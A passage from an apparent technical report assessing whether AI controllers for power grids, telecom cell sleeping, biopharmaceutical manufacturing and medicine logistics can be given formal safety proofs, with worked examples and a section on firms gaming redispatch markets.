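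Newer tools instead bound each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's input *z* lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above (*z* + 1)/2. A tool can quickly carry these lines through the network to get a sound but loose bound on the network's output. It can then split the input range of selected units and bound each part separately, which tightens the bound but takes time. If the tool runs out of time, the last bound it proved is still valid.

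Giraud and colleagues used the fast version during training, to reduce the network's proved worst case, and the slower version afterwards. They tested grids of 57 to 793 buses and let every load vary between 60% and 100% of its normal value. The networks that predict voltages had three hidden layers of 100 to 250 units. The table gives their largest voltage violations, or the furthest a voltage could go beyond its permitted range.

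| Grid | Units per layer | Search limit | Proved bound, ordinary training | Proved bound, training with bounds | Worst of 5,000 tests, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 100 s | 3.44 pu | 0.13 pu | 0.00 pu |
| 118 buses | 100 | 100 s | 1.32 pu | 0.38 pu | 0.02 pu |
| 300 buses | 150 | 300 s | 2.73 pu | 0.37 pu | 0.08 pu |
| 793 buses | 250 | 300 s | 53.0 pu | 0.35 pu | 0.05 pu |

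A bound of 53 times normal voltage is far too loose to describe a real grid's behavior. The new training method reduced the bound about 150-fold but took 28 hours instead of 20. The new network did slightly worse on the tests, with a largest violation of 0.05 pu against 0.01 pu for the ordinary network, so anyone choosing by test results alone would have picked the network with the useless bound.

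The remaining 0.35 pu is still far too much for an operator, since it allows a voltage to leave its permitted range by 35% of its normal value. Giraud and colleagues describe all the operating constraints as verified, meaning they computed a bound for each one, but the bound on line overloads reached zero only on the 57-bus grid. It is unclear how much of the gap between 0.05 and 0.35 pu comes from dangerous demands that the tests missed and how much from the looseness of the method.

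A more basic problem is that the bound applies to the grid state the network predicts, so it doesn't show that the real state is safe. The network predicts voltages, and the demand they imply at each bus need not match what customers actually use. On the 793-bus grid, the two differed by about 15% on average at individual loads, and by about 28% for reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth without doing useful work. On some lines, small voltage errors also produce very large current errors. With a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu.

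Giraud and colleagues also tried networks that predict only the generator settings and leave a conventional solver to calculate the voltages. Demand and supply then match exactly. But the solver works by repeated approximation, and the verification tools can't carry bounds through it, so they can certify the generator settings but not the line flows. At present, a complete proof is possible only if the network also predicts the voltages, which makes the predicted state slightly wrong. The researchers propose to look for proved limits on the solver's results, which would remove much of this difficulty.

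Their proofs also assume one fixed network. If a line goes out of service, the matrix describing the grid changes and somebody has to run the verification again. A gatekeeper that checks one dispatch at a time avoids this, provided its input includes which lines are in service.

### A thousand homes on one feeder

Unlike these benchmarks, the candidate task has the added difficulty of a controller spread over many small devices. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) studied this version in *GradMAP*, as part of SAGEflex, Oxford's ARIA-funded project. They simulated 1,000 homes on a 123-bus feeder, the part of a network that delivers power to a neighbourhood. Each home had a battery, a heat pump or a small generator, controlled by its own neural network.

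In operation, each network uses only its own home's data, without any outside communication. The networks learn to coordinate during training. A full AC model of the feeder calculates how far the homes' combined actions break its limits and how a change in each home's power would affect the violation. The training program uses these results to adjust the 1,000 networks, and it increases the penalty on violations for as long as they persist. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics processor, three to five times faster than comparable methods. In tests on new data, the method had among the lowest costs and violations of those compared.

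Zhou and colleagues minimised violations and measured those that remained, but they did not prove a limit on them. The design also makes a proof awkward. A gatekeeper could collect all 1,000 planned actions and check the feeder as a whole with a single power-flow calculation, but this would bring back the communication that the method was meant to avoid, and the homes would have to wait for the result.

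Alternatively, a verifier could assume that every device may do anything within its power rating, then prove that the feeder can handle every combination. This is the argument used for the street with ten chargers, and it needs no communication and no analysis of the neural networks. But it works only for feeders that are safe under any controller. It fails wherever coordination is needed to protect the network, because the worst combination overloads something.

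A verifier could try to do better by analysing the 1,000 networks together with the AC equations. But the largest network that Giraud and colleagues verified had only 750 hidden units, and its bounds were already too loose to use. A more promising compromise might be to give each home a tighter power limit for the next half-hour and let its network choose freely within that limit. The proof would then concern the limits, which change slowly and which a central computer can check. The devices would lose some of the flexibility that makes them valuable.

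PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists one other main research output, a study of AI data centres that help steady the grid's frequency. In the study, a learned controller limits the power of the graphics processors in real time. The group describes this as a demonstration of potential, and neither of the listed results is a safety proof.

### Stability after a fault

All the limits described so far apply to a grid that has settled. After a short circuit or the sudden loss of a power plant, the generators speed up or slow down relative to each other for some seconds, and they may fall out of sync altogether. The grid can fail after such a disturbance even if its dispatch satisfies every steady limit.

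The two-point line is enough to show how a stability proof works. Suppose a generator sends 1 unit down the line to a large grid, so that θ is 30 degrees. Let ω be the speed at which θ changes, *M* the generator's inertia and *D* its damping, which acts like friction. Then:

*M* · dω/dt = 1 − 2 sin θ − *D*ω

The first term on the right is the power from the turbine and the second is the power the line carries away. Now define an energy, with θ in radians and θ₀ as the normal angle of 30 degrees:

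E = ½*M*ω² − (θ − θ₀) − 2(cos θ − cos θ₀)

Differentiating this gives dE/dt = −*D*ω², which is never positive, so the energy never rises once the fault is over. This makes E a *Lyapunov function*. The generator loses step if θ passes 150 degrees, where the energy is at least 1.37. If the angle is below 150 degrees and the energy is below 1.37 when the fault ends, the generator therefore can't reach 150 degrees. The function E − 1.37 is a *barrier certificate*, meaning its zero level separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones.

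An engineer can use the result to work out how fast the protection must act. If a short circuit stops all flow along the line, the generator cannot deliver its power and accelerates. Working backwards from 1.37 shows that the protection has to clear the fault before the angle passes about 79 degrees. The proof covers infinitely many possible disturbances without simulating any of them.

For a lossless grid with many generators, a similar energy function can be built by adding the energies of the machines and the lines. The hard part is finding the lowest energy at which any group of machines can break away, because the function has many peaks and valleys to search. If the value used is too high, the proof is wrong, and if it is too low, the proof rejects disturbances the grid would survive. Line resistance adds another difficulty because the simple energy may then rise as well as fall.

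The formula also assumes heavy rotating machines. Batteries, solar panels and most car chargers connect through power electronics, whose response to a fault depends on how the manufacturer programmed them. A proof for the candidate task would need a model of that behaviour, which the manufacturer may not have published.

The larger results described above do not fill this gap. Giraud and colleagues consider steady-state dispatches and leave even the limits on how fast generators can change their output to future work. Zhou and colleagues likewise check the feeder's steady voltages and flows at each time step.

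### The grid's apparent scores

These scores are for balancing a grid with many small devices. They are based on the model's assumptions being true, which favors the grid on several criteria.

| Criterion | Apparent score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known and predictable dynamics | 2 | The steady-state physics is settled, but behaviour after a fault depends on simplifications |
| Observable state | 2 | Meters can supply the main quantities, but each home's controller sees only its own data |
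| Closed boundary | 3 | In the model, every device has a fixed rating and nobody reacts to the controller, for instance through a market |
| Statable specification | 3 | The limits on lines, voltage and frequency are numbers |
| Checkable proof | 1–2 | Checking one steady dispatch is fast, but proofs for learned controllers or for stability are small or loose |
| Trusted signals | 3 | The model takes every measurement and command as genuine |
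| Safe fallback | 2 | Operators can return to conventional dispatch and spare plants, though starting a plant takes time |

Power grids get their lowest score on checkable proof, even though the mathematics is the main reason people propose them. They score 2 if a gatekeeper approves each dispatch separately and the specification covers only steady limits, because the calculation is quick for grids of realistic size. They score 1 if the proof must show that a learned controller is safe for every demand, or that the grid will ride through a fault.

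The first version is much more likely to work soon. It would also be useful, because the gatekeeper would stop an AI from ordering a dispatch that overloads a line in the model. But the original specification also limits frequency, which can go outside its limits within seconds of a plant failing. A team that chose this version would have to leave frequency to the existing controls.

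## Telecommunications, manufacturing and logistics: what can be computed and proved

Telecommunications, manufacturing and logistics each include problems that are easier to verify than those of a power grid. A router follows written rules, a safety switch is either open or closed, and the length of a delivery round is the sum of its legs. But the candidate tasks also depend on phone traffic, living cells and demand for medicines, which are much harder to put limits on.

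### Proofs about router configurations

A router looks up each packet of data in a table to decide where to send it next. It builds this table from rules that engineers write, and a large network can have millions of lines of them. A network verifier reads the rules and determines whether packets of a given class can get from one place to another (reachability) or never can (isolation).

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) defines reachability as follows. Let *x* be the state of the network, including its tables and filters, and let *Fₓ(v, c)* be the next stop for packets of class *c* at router *v*. Applying *Fₓ* repeatedly from a source *s* gives a path that ends in delivery, ends when a router drops the packet, or loops. The destination *t* is reachable if the path ends at *t* without a drop or a loop. Reachability can be computed exactly because the rules are text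 and there are finitely many kinds of packet.

There are still far too many possible packets to test one at a time. According to *Aether* (2026), Header Space Analysis pioneered the use of mathematical proof instead of testing to check configurations. It treats the addresses and other fields at the front of a packet as a string of bits, then sends whole sets of these strings through a model of the network at once.

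Suppose a hospital's guest Wi-Fi has 65,536 addresses, none of which should be able to reach the server that holds patient records. An engineer writes a filter to block them but mistypes the range, so it covers only the first 32,768. Someone who tests the filter from a guest laptop has an even chance of getting a blocked address and concluding that the filter works. The verifier finds the mistake with one subtraction: it removes the blocked addresses from the full set, which leaves 32,768 that can still reach the server.

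Batfish, a widely cited analysis tool, can check a network configuration change before anyone installs it. According to *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Batfish reads the configuration files, simulates how the routers would share routes, builds each router's table, and follows the tables to answer questions about paths.

Engineers rarely change every router at the same instant, so a verifier must check the intermediate configurations as well as the final one to catch faults that occur during an update. Suppose router A sends its packets for a server through router B, which has a link to the server. An engineer wants to take that link out of service, so she plans to have A use its own link to the server and B send its packets through A. Both arrangements work, but if B changes first, A and B will pass the packets back and forth until A changes too.

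Size is a more serious obstacle. The Microsoft network that Ding and colleagues describe connects more than 300 data centres, each with over 10,000 routers. In their experiments, Batfish took more than an hour to analyse one flow of traffic across 3,000 routers and more than four hours for 6,000. At 8,000 routers, it ran out of memory on a server with a terabyte of RAM. Engineers get round this by using their experience to choose a subset of devices to analyse. This can find mistakes, but it is a sound over-approximation only if the model allows for anything the omitted routers might do in reality.

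Ding and colleagues tried AI agents instead. GPT-5.4, with tools to look up the relevant lines, traced paths with 99.5% accuracy in generated networks of up to 50,000 routers. When the task involved traffic between data centres or several changes at once, its accuracy fell from over 90% on dozens of routers to somewhere above 70% on thousands. Even 99.5% is too low for a system that decides which changes to allow. If engineers made one change an hour, the agent would be wrong about once every eight days, and nobody would know which answer was wrong.

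A more promising approach is the easier task of checking a network's configurations against its design, which doesn't require simulating the network. In *Axiom* (Schneider and Vanbever, 2026), operators write the design by specifying how the network should achieve its behaviour, for instance that every router must have a direct session with every other router for exchanging routes. On generated configurations for 754 routers, which have 283,881 pairs to check, the checker processed 4.58 million lines in 2.64 seconds. The design took 140 lines.

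The checker rejects networks that work but follow a different design, though this caution is acceptable in a gatekeeper. It also does not check whether the design itself is correct, so if the design is wrong, every configuration can pass and the network can still fail.

Despite this progress, Schneider and Vanbever write that only a small fraction of production networks use verifiers. They attribute this to the need for very accurate models of each device, poor scaling, and reports that describe a fault without locating the line that caused it. *Aether* describes a similar situation, with Batfish as a notable exception, and says that cloud operators such as Microsoft and Alibaba contribute much of the applied research.

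Real networks also connect to outside networks. One of the test cases in *CB-VER* (2026), a study of verifying networks in modules, is Internet2, a wide-area network with ten internal routers and 283 external neighbours. A verifier can prove that Internet2's own rules block certain routes from outside, but not that the neighbours will route traffic sensibly.

### What a sleeping radio cell can guarantee

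Little of this carries over to the candidate task, because radio signals have to pass through walls and users move around. Switching off a cell therefore doesn't have a discrete effect on callers, even though the command itself is discrete, like a routing rule.

In *An Evaluation of RAN Sustainability Strategies in Production Networks*, Martínez-Durive, Suáres-Varela and colleagues tested five ways of putting cells to sleep in a working network. The network's layout helped, because low-frequency antennas provided coverage and high-frequency antennas added capacity. The strategies put capacity cells to sleep when the load in their group fell below one threshold and woke them when it rose above a higher one. The gap between the thresholds kept cells from repeatedly switching on and off.

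An operator can guarantee that the cells providing coverage stay on. In the five-carrier sector that *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) evaluated, one "anchor" carrier, or band of frequencies, stayed on while the others switched on and off. A gatekeeper could enforce this by refusing any command to turn off the anchor, without needing a traffic forecast or a radio model. This guarantees at least the coverage that the anchor provides alone, but a person in a cellar reached only by another carrier would still lose the connection when that carrier switched off.

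Preventing overload is harder. Suppose the anchor can carry 100 units of traffic, the sleeping cells wake when the load passes 60, and the controller checks every 15 minutes, as in that evaluation. Ignoring the time the cells need to wake, the anchor is safe only if the load can't grow by more than 40 units in 15 minutes. No law of physics prevents faster growth, and a delayed train full of passengers could easily cause it.

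The modeller could instead assume that every phone in the area may demand its maximum at any moment. That would be sound, but the cells could probably never enter sleep mode. The same problem arose for the street, where any household might install a 22-kilowatt charger.

A limit on load growth is easier to justify when the controller reacts faster. Cells in deeper sleep save more power but take longer to wake, as *A Survey on AI-driven Energy Optimisation* (2024) explains. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving* (2024) describes modes whose switching times range from 1 millisecond to at least 1 second. If the controller checked the load every second and the cells woke within another second, the anchor would be safe as long as the load grew by no more than 20 units a second, which is 450 times the previous limit. This is still an assumption about people, but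 a crowded train is much less likely to violate it.

Beyond that, operators have statistical evidence. *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* reports a 15% energy saving over a month of operating data while meeting a service-quality objective of 95%. This result covers one month on one set of cells and doesn't bound how the network will perform when traffic changes. *Conditional What-If Generation for Radio Access Network Energy* (2026) notes that past measurements cover only some radio configurations and operating conditions, and proposes using generative AI to produce plausible power data for the rest. Such data can help engineers compare policies, but they don't show how often a dangerous surge will occur.

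In the trial by Martínez-Durive and colleagues, identical thresholds were too conservative for some cells and disruptive for others. The sparse region had 0.21 antennas per square kilometre, compared with 5.41 in the dense one, so a sleeping cell in the sparse region had far fewer neighbours to take over its traffic. The researchers suggest that machine learning could adjust the thresholds to each cell. That would probably save more energy, but a verifier would then have to account for changing thresholds.

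How much extra energy the AI saves matters because simple thresholds are much easier to verify. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) reports a large field trial in which two AI methods saved 26.6% and 34.16% compared with no energy saving. They beat conventional methods by 5.32 and 12.88 percentage points, which implies that conventional methods already saved about 21%. An operator that lost confidence in the AI could therefore return to fixed thresholds and keep most of the savings.

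Savings elsewhere vary widely. *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026), from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, reports savings of 5–15% in live deployments and up to 40% in some cases for radio network power or cooling systems, but describes scaling as difficult. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that the Norwegian operator Telenor saved 4% by powering down components based on traffic forecasts.

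None of these results comes from Net AI's ARIA project, whose main described output is still the synthetic data and test environments. Net AI is also a partner in ORIGAMI, a European research project on 6G networks. The project's interim report, CORDIS's *Optimized resource integration and global architecture for mobile infrastructure for 6G*, lists a 30% power saving in radio units from a system called KAIROS, but it doesn't attribute the saving to Net AI or describe a safety proof for cell sleeping.

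### Interlocks and living cultures

Factories contain a great deal of logic that a verifier can treat much like a routing table. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that controls a machine by repeating a short cycle in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs. An interlock is a rule in the program that blocks a dangerous action, such as running the motor of a mixing tank while the hatch is open.

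Suppose an engineer writes this line:

motor = start OR (motor AND hatch closed)

She wants the start button to start the motor and the motor to keep running while the hatch is closed. To test the program, she opens the hatch while the motor is running, and the motor stops as it should. But if somebody presses the start button while the hatch is open, the motor starts.

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. This system has three yes-or-no values at the start of each cycle (the button, the hatch, and whether the motor was running), so there are only eight combinations. The checker immediately finds the two bad ones, in which somebody presses the button while the hatch is open, and shows the engineer how to reproduce them. She can then move the brackets:

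motor = (start OR motor) AND hatch closed

Now the motor is off in all four combinations where the hatch is open. The proof covers every sequence of button presses, as long as the controller runs this program and the hatch sensor works.

Real programs have many more states, because each extra yes-or-no value doubles the number. Model checkers deal with this by processing sets of states together, as network verifiers do with addresses. They can also let an irrelevant variable take any value, which is a sound over-approximation. For example, if the interlock holds for every temperature reading, engineers don't need to model the temperature.

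The rule has to cover the actual hazard, though. The proof shows that the program never signals the motor to run while the hatch is open, but heavy blades can keep turning for several seconds after the power goes off. To protect an operator's hand, the engineer would need a lock that keeps the hatch shut until the blades have stopped.

A gatekeeper for drug production could work in much the same way. In *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH describes an AI that recommends production recipes, with limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure and stirring speed. The system would reject any recipe that breaks these limits, either as written or in simulation. Comparing a requested temperature with a limit is trivial. Predicting the temperature in a large vessel is harder because it requires a model of heat transfer and mixing, but engineers can build one from known physics.

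The candidate task also requires the batch to turn out well, which depends on living cells. HASH notes that biologics, the drugs these cells produce, are much more sensitive to process conditions than chemically synthesised drugs. Their yields vary inherently, their production times are longer and less predictable, and moving a process between sites is difficult.

Manufacturing plants have working controllers. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning applications for cultured meat* (2024) describes two traditional kinds for mammalian cells. One adjusts the inputs according to how far a measurement is from its target, and the other uses a model to plan them in advance. *Applications of Machine Learning in Biopharmaceutical Process Development and Manufacturing* (2023) lists experiments with model-based control in vessels from 1 to 300 litres. In one, a controller adjusted the feed to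 a 15-litre culture to keep glucose at 11 millimoles per litre. Keeping glucose on target is only one of the conditions for a good batch.

No single accuracy figure would describe bioprocess models, because accuracy depends on the cells, the vessel and how far ahead the model has to predict. The last of these matters a lot. If cells multiply at a constant rate μ, their number after time *t* is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(μt)

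If a model assumes that cells grow at 0.03 per hour, doubling about every 23 hours, but a batch grows a tenth faster, at 0.033, the batch will have 7% more cells than predicted after one day and 43% more after five. A real culture slows down as it runs short of nutrients, so the error wouldn't keep growing like this. But more cells use more oxygen and food, so a feeding plan that was adequate on the first day could starve the culture by the fifth.

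Frequent measurements keep the error small, because each one updates the state from which the model predicts. Several of the experiments in the 2023 review used intervals of six hours or a day, and relied partly on samples that someone had to remove and analyse. Sensors that measure the culture directly would therefore strengthen a guarantee more than a better proof would.

Even then, a proof needs a limit on how much growth rates vary between batches, and this limit has to come from records. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 streets, a plant needs about 300 batches, all within the limit, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred will exceed it. At 30 batches a year that takes ten years, and the process would have to stay the same throughout.

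The Birmingham and AstraZeneca project might show how to handle this variation, but it has not yet published a result that settles the question. The University of Birmingham's record lists the project as active but includes no outputs.

### A delivery round that is easy to check

Logistics has the largest gap in difficulty between finding a good answer and checking one. A van with 15 stops can visit them in about 1.3 trillion orders. Finding the shortest route is hard, but checking whether a proposed route meets its deadlines takes only some addition.

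Suppose a van leaves a depot at 9:00 with vaccines for three clinics. The drives take 30, 40 and 35 minutes, and unloading takes 10 minutes at each stop. The van reaches the first clinic at 9:30, the second at 10:20 and the third at 11:05. If the third clinic needs its vaccines by 11:30, the plan passes with 25 minutes to spare. A gatekeeper could easily check plans like this for thousands of vans, and the check would be the same whether an AI or a human dispatcher wrote the plan.

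The plan passes only because the driving times are fixed. The van has 150 minutes and spends 20 of them unloading at the first two clinics, which leaves 130 for 105 minutes of driving. If traffic makes every drive 25% longer, the van arrives about a minute late. A sound model of city traffic would have to allow for much worse delays, so no useful plan could guarantee an 11:30 arrival.

Guaranteeing that the vaccines stay cold is much easier. If the cool box keeps its temperature for four hours, the drives could take more than twice as long as planned without spoiling the vaccines. The four-hour limit comes from tests of the box's insulation, and the guarantee doesn't depend much on traffic. If the van is later still, the driver can withhold the vaccines, which satisfies a rule against delivering spoiled products but leaves the patients at the third clinic unvaccinated.

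The same thing happens on a larger scale in production schedules. A program can quickly check that no machine has two jobs at once and that every ingredient arrives before the step that uses it. But according to HASH, planners often build schedules on nominal production times, yields and transport times that differ significantly from the real ones. Over a long order, these errors add up and cause bottlenecks and missed deliveries. Customs clearance times also vary widely by country.

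HASH would therefore give each step a range of likely times in the world model. For plans that look five to ten years ahead, it says a system can offer only probability estimates under different assumptions. That position is sensible, but such estimates are much weaker than the sound bound that ARIA's programme wanted a verifier to produce.

### How much stock a guarantee needs

A probabilistic guarantee is easy to write down for inventory. Suppose a warehouse restocks every week and demand for a medicine averages 100 packs a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. The operator wants at most a 1% chance of running out during a year. A chance of at most 1 in 5,200 each week is enough, because 52 × 1/5,200 = 1/100. This holds even if the weeks aren't independent.

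If demand follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the warehouse needs about 171 packs at the start of each week. However, the operator may not know the shape of the distribution, and the extremes are exactly where the records are thinnest. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality holds for every possible shape:

P(demand ≥ mean + *k* standard deviations) ≤ 1 / (1 + *k*²)

To get the right-hand side down to 1 in 5,200, *k* has to be about 72.1. The warehouse then needs 100 + 72.1 × 20 = 1,542 packs, or more than 15 weeks of average demand.

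Both figures come from correct proofs. The operator could hold about 1,370 fewer packs by assuming a normal distribution, but if that assumption is wrong in the extremes, the 1% is no longer guaranteed. Holding the larger stock is also a problem for medicines, because they expire. HASH mentions that many customers require a minimum remaining shelf life, for example six months.

Even 1,542 packs are enough only if the estimates of average weekly demand and its spread are right. If an epidemic raises average demand to 2,000 packs a week, the warehouse will be empty within days. An inventory guarantee therefore mostly covers ordinary years, although the medicines matter most in exceptional ones.

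The calculation also assumes that next week's delivery will arrive. In a real supply chain that delivery can fail too, and one port closure might delay two suppliers whose delays the model treats as independent. An ARIA-funded University of Oxford project on AI systems for business processes would use probabilistic models and automated analysis to give quantitative guarantees. Such methods can calculate the combined probability of many possible delays, but they still require the probability of each one and some information about which delays occur together.

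### What HASH has produced

HASH has published the most of the three projects. During 2025 it worked with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams to turn a library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models. It also generated synthetic data so that people can build prototypes without a company's records, but it says proper validation still requires real data.

Its software includes Petrinaut, a tool for drawing and simulating Petri nets, in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A token for a batch of medicine, for example, might move from "awaiting test" to "released" and then to "delivered". A verifier can check whether any sequence of permitted steps takes a failed batch to "delivered". This is similar to checking whether a guest's packet can reach the hospital's server, and is just as suitable for proof when the number of batches and steps is modest.

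HASH's models do not yet provide probabilistic proofs of safety, though Vilkinsons wrote in May 2026 that HASH was excited about extending them to do so. ARIA credits the team with having "identified and validated" the most promising applications, but according to HASH's own report, pilots starting in 2026 still have to validate whether those applications are technically feasible and safe in operation. HASH says it deliberately favoured pilots with clearer decision logic and less dependence on hardware. This is a reasonable way to start, but success in those pilots would be weaker evidence that the approach works for harder decisions, such as who gets scarce stock.

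### Apparent scores for the three domains

Like the grid scores, these scores depend on the models' assumptions being true. They apply to the candidate tasks, so the excellent proofs about routers don't raise the score for sleeping cells.

| Criterion | Telecommunications: cell sleeping | Manufacturing: biopharmaceutical process | Logistics: medicine supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and predictable dynamics | 1: switching is predictable, but nothing firmly limits how fast traffic grows | 1: heat and mixing follow known physics, but cells vary between batches | 1: stock and times add up exactly, but demand and delays have no firm limits |
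| Observable state | 2: cells measure their load, but the signal at each phone is less certain | 1: temperature is immediate, but some key concentrations arrive late | 2: records can cover stock and shipments, with gaps |
| Closed boundary | 3: the model treats users as traffic that doesn't react | 3: the model contains only the vessel, its inputs and its controller | 3: the model gives suppliers and customers fixed patterns of behaviour |
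| Statable specification | 2: coverage rules are exact, but the acceptable rate of failed connections is a trade-off | 2: operating limits are numbers, but they only partly determine the quality of the drug | 1–2: a ban on spoiled deliveries is exact, but fair allocation is not |
| Checkable proof | 2: switching rules are quick to check, and overload can be checked with simplified traffic | 1–2: interlocks suit model checking, but proofs about cultures are much harder | 2: fixed plans are quick to check, but probabilities across a network need simplifications |
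| Trusted signals | 3: the model takes every signal as genuine | 3: the same assumption | 3: the same assumption |
| Safe fallback | 3: the operator can wake every cell within about a second | 2: a conventional controller can take over, but perhaps too late to save the batch | 2: planners can withhold doubtful shipments and use spare stock while it lasts |

Each task's lowest score is 1, at least partly because of its dynamics. On the grid, the weak point was the proof. Controllers for cells, cultures or medicines need better bounds on what can happen, so faster verifiers would help them less than they would help a grid controller.

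Cell sleeping has the best profile of the three, largely because the operator can undo the AI's decision by switching the cells back on. Telecommunications is known for formal proof mostly because of router configurations. An AI that edited those configurations would score 3 for dynamics within the operator's own network, and 2 for proof at the sizes current verifiers can handle.

In manufacturing, the parts that rate highly are the interlocks and equipment limits, which protect the staff and the vessel whatever the cells are doing. In logistics, they are the checks on a finished plan and the rule that a failed batch must never reach a patient. A gatekeeper could satisfy that rule by never delivering anything, so it needs a second rule about supply, which, unlike the first, depends on the forecast.

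## Markets and firms that respond to the controller

All four candidate tasks scored 3 for closed boundary because their models gave everything outside the controller a fixed pattern of behaviour. That is reasonable for the weather, which the controller doesn't affect. But a power company can study what the controller pays for and change its plans to collect the money.

Engineers fit the AI's world model to records of how firms behaved under the old controller, but the proof has to cover how firms will behave under the AI. Firms, unlike the weather, may behave very differently when the controller changes, so deploying the AI can make its own world model false.

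Ordinary forecast error is easier to deal with because more data reduces it. When firms respond to the controller, more data from before deployment only makes a team more confident in the wrong figure. Even 300 years without a failure would be weak evidence about δ, the probability that the assumptions fail, if firms had no reason to exploit the old controller. Independent errors also partly cancel out. If 1,000 small generators each miss their forecasts by about 1 MW, the total is typically wrong by about 32 MW, compared with 1,000 MW if they all move 1 MW in the same direction to earn the same payment.

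### Selling power that the line cannot carry

Power grids have the best-documented cases. In Europe, companies trade most electricity a day ahead in single-price zones, without accounting for the power lines inside each zone. Great Britain is one zone. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the system operator changes the schedule through *redispatch*, reducing output on one side of the line and increasing it on the other.

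Suppose a line from north to south can carry 500 MW, and northern wind farms have already sold that much to southern customers. A northern gas plant needs €60 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs, so it would normally stay off at the market price of €50. But its owner expects redispatch, so he offers 100 MW below cost and sells it at €50. The schedule now puts 600 MW on the line, and the operator has to remove 100 MW. Power is plentiful in the north, so the plant can buy back its 100 MW at €30. It produces nothing and earns 100 × (50 − 30) = €2,000 an hour.

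The operator must also replace the 100 MW in the south. If a plant there charges €70 per MWh at short notice, the operator pays €7,000 an hour and receives €3,000 from the northern plant, for a net cost of €4,000 an hour. The same plants run as would have run without the gaming.

Economists call this the increase-decrease or "inc-dec" game. *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* (Hirth and Schlecht, 2020) uses a game-theoretical model to show that it worsens congestion and works even under perfect competition. The owner of the plant in the example only needs to predict that the two prices will differ, not influence either one. In the Italian market, the amount of redispatch required from a plant depends on the offers that its owner and other companies made a day earlier, according to *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022).

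Suppose an AI can relieve up to 150 MW of overload by shifting the use of batteries and heat pumps on both sides of the line. Before the AI was deployed, the operator only reimbursed plants for their costs, and the scheduled overload never exceeded 120 MW. A team uses this record to prove that the AI can always protect the line. The AI then buys relief at market prices, the gas plant sells its extra 100 MW, and the overload can reach 220 MW, which is more than the AI can relieve. The team read its records correctly, but the AI's payments gave the plant a reason to behave differently.

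Germany uses cost-based rather than market-based redispatch. According to *Zonal vs. Nodal Pricing* (2024), this leaves generators indifferent to the earlier market outcome. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, cites a forecast by Hirth and others that switching to market-based redispatch would increase German redispatch volumes by 300 to 700%. *Redispatching Arrangements in Europe against the Background of the Clean Energy Package* (2021), a report by the European energy regulators' group CEER, quotes an exemption in European law from market-based redispatch for grids where congestion is so predictable that firms would regularly bid strategically and make it worse.

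### What British regulators found

Britain pays market prices for redispatch, so it offers evidence of how real firms respond. After the Scottish market joined the market of England and Wales in 2005, the lines across the border became a bottleneck. Holmberg reports estimates by the regulator, Ofgem, that firms with local market power raised redispatch costs there by £106–115 million, and that inc-dec gaming added £19–36 million. A UK government impact assessment cites Ofgem's figure of about £125 million for exploitative behaviour in 2008/09.

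Pure inc-dec gaming may not require market power, but market power caused most of the damage in these estimates. Holmberg also cites Pavlovic and colleagues, who argue that the gaming would be a much smaller problem without market power. A modeller could therefore concentrate on the few firms that an operator can't do without.

In 2012 Britain introduced a licence condition that forbids generators from obtaining an excessive benefit when the grid operator needs them to reduce output because of a network constraint. Ofgem's *Notice of decision to impose a financial penalty* (2023) describes how South Humber Bank, a large gas-fired power station, broke this condition. The operator often had to reduce the station's output, because a fault that disconnected it at full output could have changed the grid's frequency fast enough to trip smaller generators too. Such secondary losses had contributed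 to a power cut that affected over a million customers in August 2019.

A gas-fired power station saves fuel when it reduces output, so it will usually pay the grid operator when asked to do so. From October 2019, South Humber Bank stopped offering to pay. It also began running on most nights and in the middle of most days, instead of mainly at peak times, which gave the operator more output to cut. By May 2021 the operator had accepted about 2.9 terawatt-hours of its bids to reduce output, far more than from any other generator. The owner agreed to pay £23.63 million. The owner said it had not known about the constraint, and Ofgem found no evidence that it intended to break the rule.

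This case should worry anyone designing a guarantee, because the operator had to accept a poor price when it had a strict safety limit and only one practical way to stay within it. A controller that must never break a limit is in the same position whenever only one firm can provide what it needs to stay within that limit, even if the firm doesn't understand why its bids keep succeeding.

Wind farms could profit in a different way, by overstating their forecasts, because the operator used those forecasts to calculate how much output it was paying them to withhold. Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* reports that Beatrice, a wind farm off the Scottish coast, overstated its generation by 6 to 10% between September 2021 and July 2022. Energy Voice reports an overstatement of about 26% at Dorenell, another Scottish wind farm, from 2018 to June 2023. Holmberg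 cites a Bloomberg estimate that such exaggeration costs consumers about £100 million a year. Ofgem's cases against the two companies, however, were about excessive prices, and both companies said their breaches were unintentional.

A false forecast from a wind farm can do more harm to a verified controller than a high price, because the controller uses the forecast as data. Encrypting the forecast would not help, since it really does come from the wind farm. This report therefore counts such forecasts under "closed boundary" rather than "trusted signals".

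Ofgem (2024) listed five generators that had agreed since the start of 2023 to pay a total of £78.2 million for breaking the licence condition. It had already added another, the *Inflexible Offers Licence Condition*, in October 2023. According to Ofgem (2025), this followed a sharp increase in balancing costs over two winters, when the operator paid certain thermal plants significant amounts. Holmberg describes a tactic that Bloomberg reported in March 2023. Some plants have to cool down for several hours before they can run again, so a critical plant would announce a shutdown several hours before the operator needed it. The operator then had to buy the plant's expensive power for those hours to keep it online. Regulators have mostly written these rules after somebody found the tactic. A team proving a guarantee would have to list the tactics beforehand or prove a result that doesn't depend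 on them.

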